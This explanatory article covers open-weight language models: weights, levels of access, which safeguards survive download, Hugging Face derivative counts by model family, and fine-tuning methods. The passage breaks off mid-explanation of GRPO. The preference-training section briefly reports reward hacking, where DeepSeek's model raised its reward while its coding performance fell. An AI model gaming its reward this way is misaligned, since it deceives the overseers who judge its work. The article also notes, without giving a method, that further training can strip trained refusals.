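# Open-weight models as starting points for fine-tuning, and what follows when model weights leak

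## What model weights are and who can change them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. Models differ mostly in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let the public use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights as files that anyone may download. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and people have made hundreds of thousands of modified versions of them. Anyone who has a model's weights, whether they were published or leaked, can train the model further to adapt it to medical notes or a minority language, or to remove its refusals.

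### Base models and post-trained models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with over 100 expert contributors (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), describes a model as layers of simple processing units, and a weight as the strength of the connection between two of them. A training program sets the weights automatically. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the program feeds the model text with the continuation hidden, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. The program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a p of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. For the largest models, pretraining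 takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model is called a base model.

A base model has been trained only to continue text. To make it respond to requests, developers train the same weights further in a stage called post-training, using examples of instructions with good answers and feedback about which answers are better.

When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of its base model GPT-3, in 2022, it compared the two models' responses to the same request. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, both are asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. Presumably such requests often appear in lists of exercises, so more exercises are a reasonable prediction.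 InstructGPT began describing people going to the moon. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, repeated the comparison with the base and post-trained versions of Ministral 3, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and found the same difference.

A model that follows instructions will also follow harmful ones. OpenAI acknowledged this about InstructGPT at the time, and called getting models to refuse reliably an open research problem. Developers now use post-training to teach models to refuse. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 and reported in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it had trained them to refuse a wide range of requests, including requests for illicit advice. A model trained this way should decline to explain how to get into a neighbour's locked house. A base model given the same request will produce whatever tends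 to follow such a sentence in its training text, which might be another question, a forum quarrel or an actual answer.

A base model has no trained refusals, but it does have the knowledge that a refusal would withhold. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and gave as one reason that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining. That figure is old, and Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a present-day post-trained model may well be able to do things that its base model cannot. Refusals, though, still come mostly from training applied to weights that already contain much of the model's knowledge.

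The line between base and post-trained models is less clear than it was. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as a relatively pure example of a base model, because developers may have trained newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, on other models' outputs. Some developers also release only the post-trained version of a model. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that the Chinese company Alibaba did this with Qwen 3 32B.

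### How big the file is

The size of a weight file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. Seven billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each take up 14 billion bytes, or 14 GB. Developers usually train at 32 or 16 bits per weight, and users often reduce this to 8 or 4 bits, which slightly reduces accuracy.

| Bits per weight | Bytes per weight | Size of a 7-billion-weight model |
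|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 28 GB |
| 16 | 2 | 14 GB |
| 8 | 1 | 7 GB |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 GB |

Real file sizes differ a little from this because developers mix precisions. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.83 billion weights, and OpenAI stores the great majority of them at 4.25 bits each. The published file is 60.8 GiB (about 65 GB). At 2 bytes per weight, it would be about 234 GB.

Training that model took 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. Downloading it over a 100-megabit home connection takes about an hour and a half. Many of the consequences of releasing or leaking weights arise because the expensive part of the work is finished by the time the file exists, and the file is easy to copy.

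### Levels of access

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models that anyone can rebuild. For each level, one can ask who can change the weights and who can stop a change or misuse.

| Level of access | Example | Who can change the weights | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Flamingo (Google) | The developer | The developer |
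| Use through an app or website | Midjourney v7 | The developer | The developer, by filtering requests or closing accounts |
| Use through a programming interface (API) | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | The developer; customers control only what they send | The developer, by the same means |
| Fine-tuning through an API | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Customers choose the training data; the developer runs the training and keeps the weights | The developer, by refusing a job or ending the service |
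| Open weights | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Anyone with the file and enough hardware | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) | Anyone, including by redoing parts of the original training | Nobody by technical means; the licence gives grounds for a legal complaint |
| Weights, data and code, without limits on use | Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Anyone, including by redoing parts of the original training | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

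The large step is from fine-tuning through an API to open weights, though the two can look alike to a customer because both let outsiders reshape a model with their own data. A customer of a fine-tuning service never receives the altered weights and can use the service only as long as the provider chooses to offer it. OpenAI is winding its service down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model, and it set October 23, 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

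OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights on August 5, 2025, and launched GPT-5 two days later. It has scheduled the original version of GPT-5 for removal from its API on December 11, 2026, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss in the same way. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI acknowledges that once the weights are out, it cannot revoke access or add protections to the copies.

Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and the code-sharing site GitHub can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues judge this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but not to a determined person who can find a re-hosted copy or already has one. Existing copies also make flaws harder to fix. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, whereas a company that serves a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once.

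Most downloadable models are open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the weights without the training data or training code. People often call these models "open source", which is wrong. Open-weight models may also carry legal limits, as Meta's Llama licences do by restricting use. The Allen Institute for AI released data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) along with Olmo 3, so that outsiders can intervene at an earlier stage as well as adjust the finished model. This extra material makes little difference to who can stop them, because anyone who holds the weights is already beyond the developer's control.

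### Which safeguards come with the file

Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Some protections are part of the model, and others are part of the system around it.

A model-level safeguard is a constraint trained into the weights, such as refusing harmful requests. Developers can also keep harmful knowledge out of the weights. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining text of gpt-oss so that the model could reveal less of it. A system-level safeguard is outside the weights, in the software and staff around them. Examples include filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of misuse, and the power to ban accounts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before they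 went live, supplied content filters and monitored for misuse.

A download includes only the safeguards built into the model itself. Someone who runs gpt-oss on their own machine gets its trained refusals and the gaps in its knowledge, but not OpenAI's filters. OpenAI also cannot watch for abuse, because it receives none of the data that people send to self-hosted copies. The company used the title "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people will build the systems and decide how to protect them. A business that offers an open-weight model to its customers can add its own filters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a safety classifier, available for download, that can be used this way. Installing such filters is optional, though, and someone who intends to misuse the model is not going to add them.

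Developers do not expect any single safeguard to be enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the standard approach as defence in depth, with safeguards at training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one layer can catch what another misses. When someone downloads the weights, the safeguards from training remain, but the developer's deployment safeguards and monitoring no longer apply. The remaining safeguards are stored in the weights, which the new holder can edit, and further training can undo them.

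### Four kinds of derivative

A derivative is a model that someone makes from the weights of an existing model, called its parent. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the derivatives on Hugging Face into four kinds, using records collected on February 3, 2026.

| Kind | What happens to the parent's weights | Number found |
|---|---|---|
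| Adapter | They stay fixed; training adjusts a small set of added weights | 270,177 |
| Fine-tune | Further training on new data changes them | 243,502 |
| Quantised copy | Rounding stores them with fewer bits | 124,908 |
| Merge | Arithmetic combines them with the weights of other models, without training | 14,455 |

A full fine-tune of a 14 GB model, saved at the same precision, is another 14 GB file that runs without the original. An adapter is usually far smaller, but it needs the original model to run. Quantisation makes a model fit on cheaper hardware but adds no new knowledge or abilities. The simplest merge averages each pair of corresponding weights in two models of identical shape.

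Training a model on another model's answers does not by itself make it a derivative of that other model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, fine-tuned smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples generated with its R1 model. The resulting models' weights derive from Llama and Qwen, even though much of their reasoning style comes from R1.

The counts leave out an unknown number of derivatives, because Wei and colleagues found a usable record of parentage for only 750,495 of the 2,556,240 models on the site. The records also cover much older and smaller language models, such as Google's BERT, as well as chatbots.

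A more common source of error is the label "base model". Hugging Face uploaders record a model's parent in a field called "base_model", which accepts any parent. The example in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation is zephyr-7b-beta, which is not a base model in the sense researchers use. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) traces it back to the true base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, from which one round of post-training produced mistral-7b-sft-beta and a further round produced Zephyr. Wei and colleagues trace a similar chain from the base model Qwen2.5-7B to its post-trained, instruction-following version and then to a quantised copy of that version. OpenAI also uses "base model" in its retirement notices for whatever model a customer has fine-tuned.

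Uploaders declare the parent model themselves in the "base_model" entry, and no one necessarily checks it. The site infers the kind of derivative unless the uploader specifies it. Readers therefore can't learn from the entry whether the parent had refusals for the derivative to inherit. They have to look up the parent, and sometimes the parent's parent.

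## Which open models developers build on

The parent entries on Hugging Face are the best public evidence of which models people choose to modify, though they are incomplete and nobody has to verify them. They show that most new derivatives at the end of 2023 started from models by Mistral, a French company. Meta's Llama models were the usual choice for much of 2024, and by the middle of 2025 Alibaba's Qwen models were well ahead of all others.

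### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

*The ATOM Report* by Lambert and Brand (2026) is the most careful month-by-month record. They track about 1,500 language models and calculate the share of each month's new derivatives built on each organisation's models.

Mistral's share peaked at 57% in December 2023, thanks to Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. A month later, Qwen's share was 1%. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and its share reached 44% in August. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 that September and began taking share from Mistral and Meta. Qwen's share was 40% or more from May 2025 on and reached 69% in February 2026. By then, Meta's share had fallen to 11%, and European developers, including Mistral, had 4% combined.

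Chinese developers together had 70% that month, so nearly all of the Chinese share was Qwen. Developers rarely built on models from DeepSeek or the other well-known Chinese laboratories.

Qwen's lasting rise began with Qwen 2.5. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became the primary choice as early as June 2024, but that date is doubtful because they attribute that month's jump mostly to spam uploads their filter missed, and Meta's peak came two months later.

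A monthly share also measures only new work. Meta's share could fall from 44% to 11% even if people kept making as many Llama derivatives as before, as long as Qwen derivatives multiplied. Alibaba also released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, which may have raised the 69% figure somewhat. Between May 2025 and March 2026, Llama and Google's Gemma models each kept about 10% of new derivatives, although Meta released little in that time, so developers evidently don't abandon a parent model that works as soon as a stronger one appears.

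Qwen took longer to pass Llama in total downloads, doing so only in September 2025. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads and Llama had 476 million.

### The totals in late 2026

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone, which implies about 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. An earlier Hugging Face article, *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, gave 27,000 for Llama, so people were still adding Llama derivatives while its share shrank.

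In the first seven months of 2026, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, a pace that would have brought the total to about 170,000 by the end of October. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the autumn report Hugging Face published on November 30, gives a total of more than 170,000, so growth seems to have continued at much the same rate.

Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta and Nvidia were among the Western developers that released popular open models in the autumn. Inkling-2-Mini, from Thinking Machines, collected 6,921 likes in 13 days, faster than any earlier Western model on Hugging Face. Users downloaded Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 2.44 million times and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B 1.25 million times. Likes are a poor guide to lasting use, though. Only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging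 Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short summary of the summer report. These numbers don't measure how many people have trained the new models further.

Alibaba has begun to publish Qwen4, the next generation of its Qwen models. By December 4, 2026, Qwen's *Collections* page on Hugging Face had a Qwen4 section, and the team had just uploaded Qwen4-35B-A3B-FP8.

### Large American models with Chinese parents

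Most of the open models above 100 billion weights that American organisations released between January and July 2026 were fine-tunes, quantised copies, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models. The fullest account of this finding from the summer report is *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻.

Conversions need no new training, and they probably make up much of that majority. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models in this period but released no original model of that size. AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 new repositories (a repository is one model's page and files), far more than anyone else, and many of them adapt models to the company's own chips. Because this work counts heavily in a tally of repositories, the tally can't show that most American laboratories train their models from Chinese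 weights.

American developers released few large original models. The main ones were Inkling (952 billion weights), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. In five of the seven months, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion weights. The largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion.

### Why the counts differ

Published totals for Qwen derivatives in 2026 range from 100,000 to more than 300,000, partly because they date from different months. In March, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reported over 100,000, and Hugging Face's spring report (2026) gave more than 113,000. The figure of 151,448 came five months later.

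The total in the same spring report rises to over 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag. Models can descend from Qwen without naming a Qwen model as their parent. For example, users have downloaded DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers, 24.7 million times. Someone who trains it further will normally list the DeepSeek model as the parent, so the new model adds to DeepSeek's total in a count of direct parents. Copies can also hide descent from Qwen. The third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models, many of them Qwen's, in forms that are easier to run or fine-tune.

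Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in an emailed statement that it had released more than 460 Qwen models and that these had led to "300,000-plus" derivatives. That is twice Hugging Face's count from the same month, so it is much too high as a count of direct derivatives on Hugging Face. If the number of models with a Qwen tag grew at the same rate as direct derivatives after March, it would have reached about 268,000 by August. Alibaba's figure is therefore plausible as a loose count of everything related to Qwen, perhaps including models on ModelScope, the company's own model library.

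Totals also depend on which kinds of derivative they include. An undated table on Hugging Face, *hf derivatives monthly*, lists derivatives by kind. Its Qwen total is between the March and August figures, so the table probably dates from the spring or early summer of 2026.

| Developer | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantised copies | Different parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 271 |
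| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 350 |
| Meta | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 16,596 | 3,592 | 12,304 | 672 | 30 |
| Mistral | 13,554 | 5,974 | 4,388 | 2,116 | 55 |
| DeepSeek | 7,439 | 2,100 | 3,131 | 1,748 | 68 |

Seventy per cent of the Qwen derivatives are adapters, which take little compute to train. Google has more full fine-tunes than Qwen, and so does Meta if the 12,056 fine-tunes of models from its older "facebook" account are included. These totals cover much more than chat models. OpenAI's derivatives come from 30 parent models, but gpt-oss has only two main versions, so many of the derivatives must come from older models of other kinds. Google's figure likewise includes derivatives of models other than Gemma.

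Repackaged files are harder to count. GGUF is a file format that lets people run models on ordinary computers, usually in quantised form. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, only 54 of them published by Qwen itself. That is three times the number of quantised Qwen copies in the table, a gap that a few months' growth can't explain. Many of the conversions may start from someone's fine-tune of Qwen or lack a usable parent entry.

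Lambert and Brand leave such files out. They count a derivative only if its parent is on their list of language models, it has more than five downloads, and it isn't a copy repackaged for local use in GGUF or MLX, a similar format for Apple computers. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, treats more than five downloads as a sign of a meaningful fine-tune. The threshold is low, as the spam of June 2024 showed, but it removes uploads that only their maker used. Adapters still count, so some of Qwen's 69% probably reflects how easy they are to produce.

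The ATOM shares are better for comparing how attractive different parent models are at a given moment, because they exclude image models, old text classifiers and most duplicates. Hugging Face's totals are more useful for judging how many modified models are in circulation.

### What the public counts leave out

Public counts of derivative models miss fine-tunes that are never published. A company that downloads a model once, trains it on internal documents and runs the result on its own servers adds one download to the public record and no derivative. Fine-tunes inside commercial products can also go uncounted, because their makers do not always disclose the parent model. The same can happen with hosted training services. Thinking Machines, for example, offers only open-weight models in its fine-tuning service Tinker, and customers don't have to publish the models they make there. Even on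 Hugging Face, Wei and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the models had a usable record of parentage.

No public data shows which way these gaps bias the public record. Hugging Face reports that Western organisations increasingly look for alternatives to Chinese models that they can use commercially. If these organisations mostly fine-tune in private, the public record overstates Qwen's share of all fine-tuning. But small Qwen models are cheap and convenient for private work too.

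Derivative counts are also a poor guide to which models people use unmodified. Lambert and Brand argue that all the available measures of use correlate strongly with Hugging Face downloads. This holds for countries, with Chinese models leading on every measure, but not for individual developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to models hosted by many companies, DeepSeek's models accounted for up to 75.6% of the text handled by the leading open models in June 2025. In January 2026 DeepSeek led with 31.1%, followed by Xiaomi with 27.2%, though neither company's models are common starting points for derivatives.

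### What makes a good parent

DeepSeek's models are heavily used but have few derivatives, mostly because of their size. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights. Even at one byte each, they take up 671 GB, and full fine-tuning needs several times as much memory as the weights alone. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token. This reduces the computation needed to run it, but anyone fine-tuning it still has to store all 671 billion.

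In the ATOM data, models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion for a third. This is partly because developers publish far more small models than large ones. In a comparison cited by Hugging Face that corrects for this, leading models with 1 to 9 billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as leading models with more than 100 billion. Automated software tests also inflate small models' download counts. Even so, an individual or a university group can usually afford to train only a small model.

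A good starting model therefore comes in many sizes. A developer can try out a dataset on the smallest version, then repeat the training on a larger one that works with the same software. Qwen's models run from 0.5 billion weights to at least 480 billion. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion, according to The AI Wire. Some of their models are excellent. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, against 70% for Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5. But most people who want to use models this large will run them as they are, or write better instructions for them, because they could not afford to retrain them.

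The licence matters most to companies that intend to sell what they build. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that let people modify and sell a work with few conditions. Of the 178 Chinese releases above 20 billion weights that Hugging Face tracked in 2026, 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used MIT, according to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Some recent large releases have tighter terms. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, lists GLM-5.3 under a custom licence. After years of custom licences for Llama, Meta released Muse-Glimmer-30B under Apache 2.0.

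Tooling is harder to measure but may matter as much. When a model family already has training scripts, quantised copies and worked examples, the next person who fine-tunes it has less to do, so a slightly stronger model with little software around it can easily be the worse choice. People outside the Qwen team made more than 99% of the GGUF conversions of its models. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the most common difficulty with open models was the cost of computing, at 27%, and 23% named the complexity of deployment. About as many had difficulty with fine-tuning or customising (18%) as found the models' performance inadequate (17%).

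Habit adds to this advantage. Hugging Face found that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, which favours a developer that releases often, as Alibaba does. Workflows already built around a model last much longer. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models in the summer report date from 2022, and none from 2026. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, almost two years after its release.

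Finally, the choice depends on whether the original developer publishes the base model. A post-trained parent already follows instructions, which saves work for anyone who only wants to add a specialism, but it also keeps its developer's choices about tone, format and refusals. Anyone who wants to make those choices themselves, or to study what post-training does, needs the base model. The base model also affects what reinforcement learning can achieve.

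Download figures suggest substantial demand for base models. By May 2026, the base version of Llama 3 8B had 42.3 million downloads and the instruction-following version had 42 million. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, the base version had 20.6 million downloads and the instruction-following version had 3.9 million. Automated requests count as downloads, so these ratios are rough.

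A model's name is not a reliable guide to whether it is a base model or a post-trained one. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is its post-trained version. In the next generation, Alibaba gave the plain name to the post-trained model, Qwen3-8B, and called the base model Qwen3-8B-Base.

### The main families compared

The table gives sizes in billions of weights. It lists specific releases because developers change their licences, and whether they publish base models, from one version to the next.

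| Family | Sizes | Licence | Published base model | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.5 to at least 480 | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Yes for Qwen2.5; for Qwen3, not at every size | Default parent for adapters and fine-tunes |
| Llama (Meta) | 1 to 405 (Llama 3 series) | Meta's own, with restrictions | Yes | Established fine-tuning workflows, especially at 8 billion |
| Gemma (Google) | 1 to 27 (main Gemma 3 models) | Google's own terms for Gemma 3 | Yes for Gemma 3 | Small and medium fine-tunes |
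| DeepSeek | 671 (V3 and R1) | MIT for R1 | Yes for V3 | Use without modification; producing training examples for smaller models |
| GLM (Z.ai) | Almost all above 70 | MIT for GLM-4.5; its own for GLM-5.3 | Yes for GLM-4.5 | Coding and agents, usually without retraining |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | About 1,000 (K2) | Modified MIT for K2 | Yes for K2 | Coding and agents, usually without retraining |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 21 and 117 | Apache 2.0 | No | Reasoning on a single machine |
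| Nemotron (Nvidia) | About 30 to 561 (Nemotron 3) | Nvidia's own licences | Yes for Nemotron 3 Nano | Deployment on Nvidia chips |
| Olmo (Allen Institute for AI) | 7 and 32 (Olmo 3) | Apache 2.0 | Yes, with intermediate checkpoints | Research on how training shapes a model |
| Mistral | 7 to 141 (Mistral 7B to Mixtral 8x22B) | Apache 2.0 for these two; tighter for some others | Yes for these two | The leading parent of 2023; general fine-tuning |

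Most of the confirmed base models in this table date from 2025 or earlier, and the same developers' 2026 models may not come with one. Anyone looking for a base model also has to check the exact size, because Alibaba withheld the base model for Qwen3-32B but released them for many other sizes.

Alibaba's newer models also use fewer of their weights for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion weights and uses 6 billion per token. Willison (2026) describes it as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. This design suits people who run models on their own machines, but it helps less with fine-tuning because all 125 billion weights still have to fit in memory. If Alibaba moved its whole range in this direction, Qwen would lose some of the convenience that made it a popular base for fine-tuning, though the range still includes small models for now.

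American models do better in the middle of the size range than their share of derivatives suggests. Lambert and Brand score a model by dividing its downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the top-ten cutoff. gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored about 11 after 60. By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as the next model in its class.

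People who want to know exactly what went into a parent model have much less choice. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Olmo is the main exception among the families in the table. It has far fewer users than Qwen, but researchers can use its data and checkpoints to work out whether a behaviour came from pretraining or a later stage.

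## How a base model is trained further

Further training starts from the base model's weights instead of random numbers. The model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, so this usually costs far less than training one from scratch. Developers use five main methods, often applying several in sequence to the same model.

| Method | What goes in | What changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
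| Continued pretraining | Plain text on a subject or in a language | Usually every weight | A base model that knows more about the subject or language |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests paired with good answers | Every weight, or an adapter | A model that answers in the manner of the examples |
| Low-rank adapter | The data of whichever method it is combined with | A small set of added weights | A small file that works only with its parent |
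| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Every weight, or an adapter | A model whose answers resemble the preferred ones |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Problems, and a program that checks answers | Every weight, or an adapter | A model that solves such problems more often |

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains the model further on next-token prediction, using text the developer has selected, such as mathematics, program code or writing in a language underrepresented in the original training data. The result is still a base model, but it has more knowledge of the chosen subject or language.

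The choice of text can matter more than the amount. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers took a small model of 1.3 billion weights and trained it on another 400 billion tokens of general text. It still solved only 2.9% of GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic word problems. After a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics, it solved 19.1%.

A much smaller collection of text can also help, though less. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models to Cantonese with 784 million tokens, about a fifth of them English to limit the loss of general knowledge. The larger model's average score on a Hong Kong benchmark rose from 67.69 to 68.47. When they let each update change the weights more, the model predicted the new text better, but its benchmark score fell to 67.65, slightly below the original model's. A falling training loss is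 therefore a poor sign of progress here, because the model may be losing other abilities as it fits the new text.

Continued pretraining can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes a code editor, tested this while developing its coding model Composer 2. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned more reward after it.

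### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the training data consists of requests paired with answers that the developer wants the model to imitate. The training program computes the same penalty as in pretraining, but only for the tokens of the answer:

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the request, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the desired answer, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the tokens of a three-token answer. The loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.1. Most of it comes from the third token, so the update mainly makes that token more likely in similar contexts.

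The answers used for training increasingly come from another model. DeepSeek had an unfinished version of its reasoning model R1 write several solutions to each of many problems and kept only the correct ones. These solutions make up most of the roughly 800,000 examples used to train both R1 and DeepSeek's Llama and Qwen derivatives. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), about 395,000 of the examples were mathematical and 211,000 were about code, and the average length was 5,355 tokens. The examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, more than five times the text that Cheng and colleagues had for continued pretraining.

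A model learns style as well as skills from its fine-tuning examples. DeepSeek had people and models rewrite R1's first fine-tuning examples in the first person because users liked that style. R1 tends to write "I" in its reasoning, while an earlier model trained without these examples wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. DeepSeek cautions that this vivid style reflects its own design choices and may lead users to trust the model too much.

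Fine-tuning on poor or scarce examples can also make a model worse. Cheng and colleagues had very little Cantonese reasoning to train on. Supervised fine-tuning cut the larger model's written reasoning to about a tenth of its earlier length, and the model's benchmark scores fell.

Updating every weight takes much more memory than running the model. *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) lists the memory needed for a model with 7 billion weights. The 16-bit weights take 14 GiB, a more precise 32-bit copy takes 28 GiB, and the optimiser, the program that sets the size of each update, needs 57 GiB to store two running averages per weight. The total is about 99 GiB, not counting temporary data, while a high-end gaming card has 32 GB.

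### Low-rank adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way to avoid most of this cost. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, called matrices. Hu and colleagues freeze each chosen matrix W and learn only a correction to it, which they write as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If the weight matrix W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, it contains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 weights. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Together they contain 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general rule that the number of adapter weights is the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs, so halving the rank to 8 halves the count to 65,536.

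BA is the same size as W, but each of its rows is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A. An adapter can therefore change all 16.8 million entries of W, but not independently. Hu and colleagues guessed that this would be enough, because adapting a trained model to a task seems to require changes in only a few directions.

Training starts with B set to zero, so BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. The training program then adjusts A and B to reduce the loss. It multiplies BA by a fixed constant divided by the rank, so that developers can try another rank without retuning all the other training settings.

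For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix and reduced the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. The file to save for each task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. Storing a hundred adapted versions therefore takes about 354 GB, for one copy of the parent and a hundred small files, whereas a hundred full fine-tunes take 35 terabytes.

After training, the developer can keep the adapter as a separate file or add BA to W. Adding it produces a complete model that runs as fast as the parent and has no separate adapter. Anyone who has A and B can subtract BA from the merged weights to recover the parent.

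Adapters matched full fine-tuning in most of the 2021 comparisons. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, one older model averaged 87.2 with an adapter and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. Those tasks were narrow, so adapters may not match full fine-tuning when training has to teach a model a great deal.

### Preference training

People can often judge which of two answers is better even if they could not write an ideal one. Preference training uses these judgements. Each training example contains a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer.

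Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes DPO as a way to align a model with human preferences without a reinforcement learning stage.

An older approach trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people or other judges prefer, then uses its scores as rewards. For R1, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that its model DeepSeek-V3 had judged. The model in training can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek saw the reward rise while performance on programming problems fell, so it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final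 stage.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs the code written for a coding problem against tests. The model learns from its own attempts, so nobody has to write example solutions.

The most influential algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each problem it works as follows:

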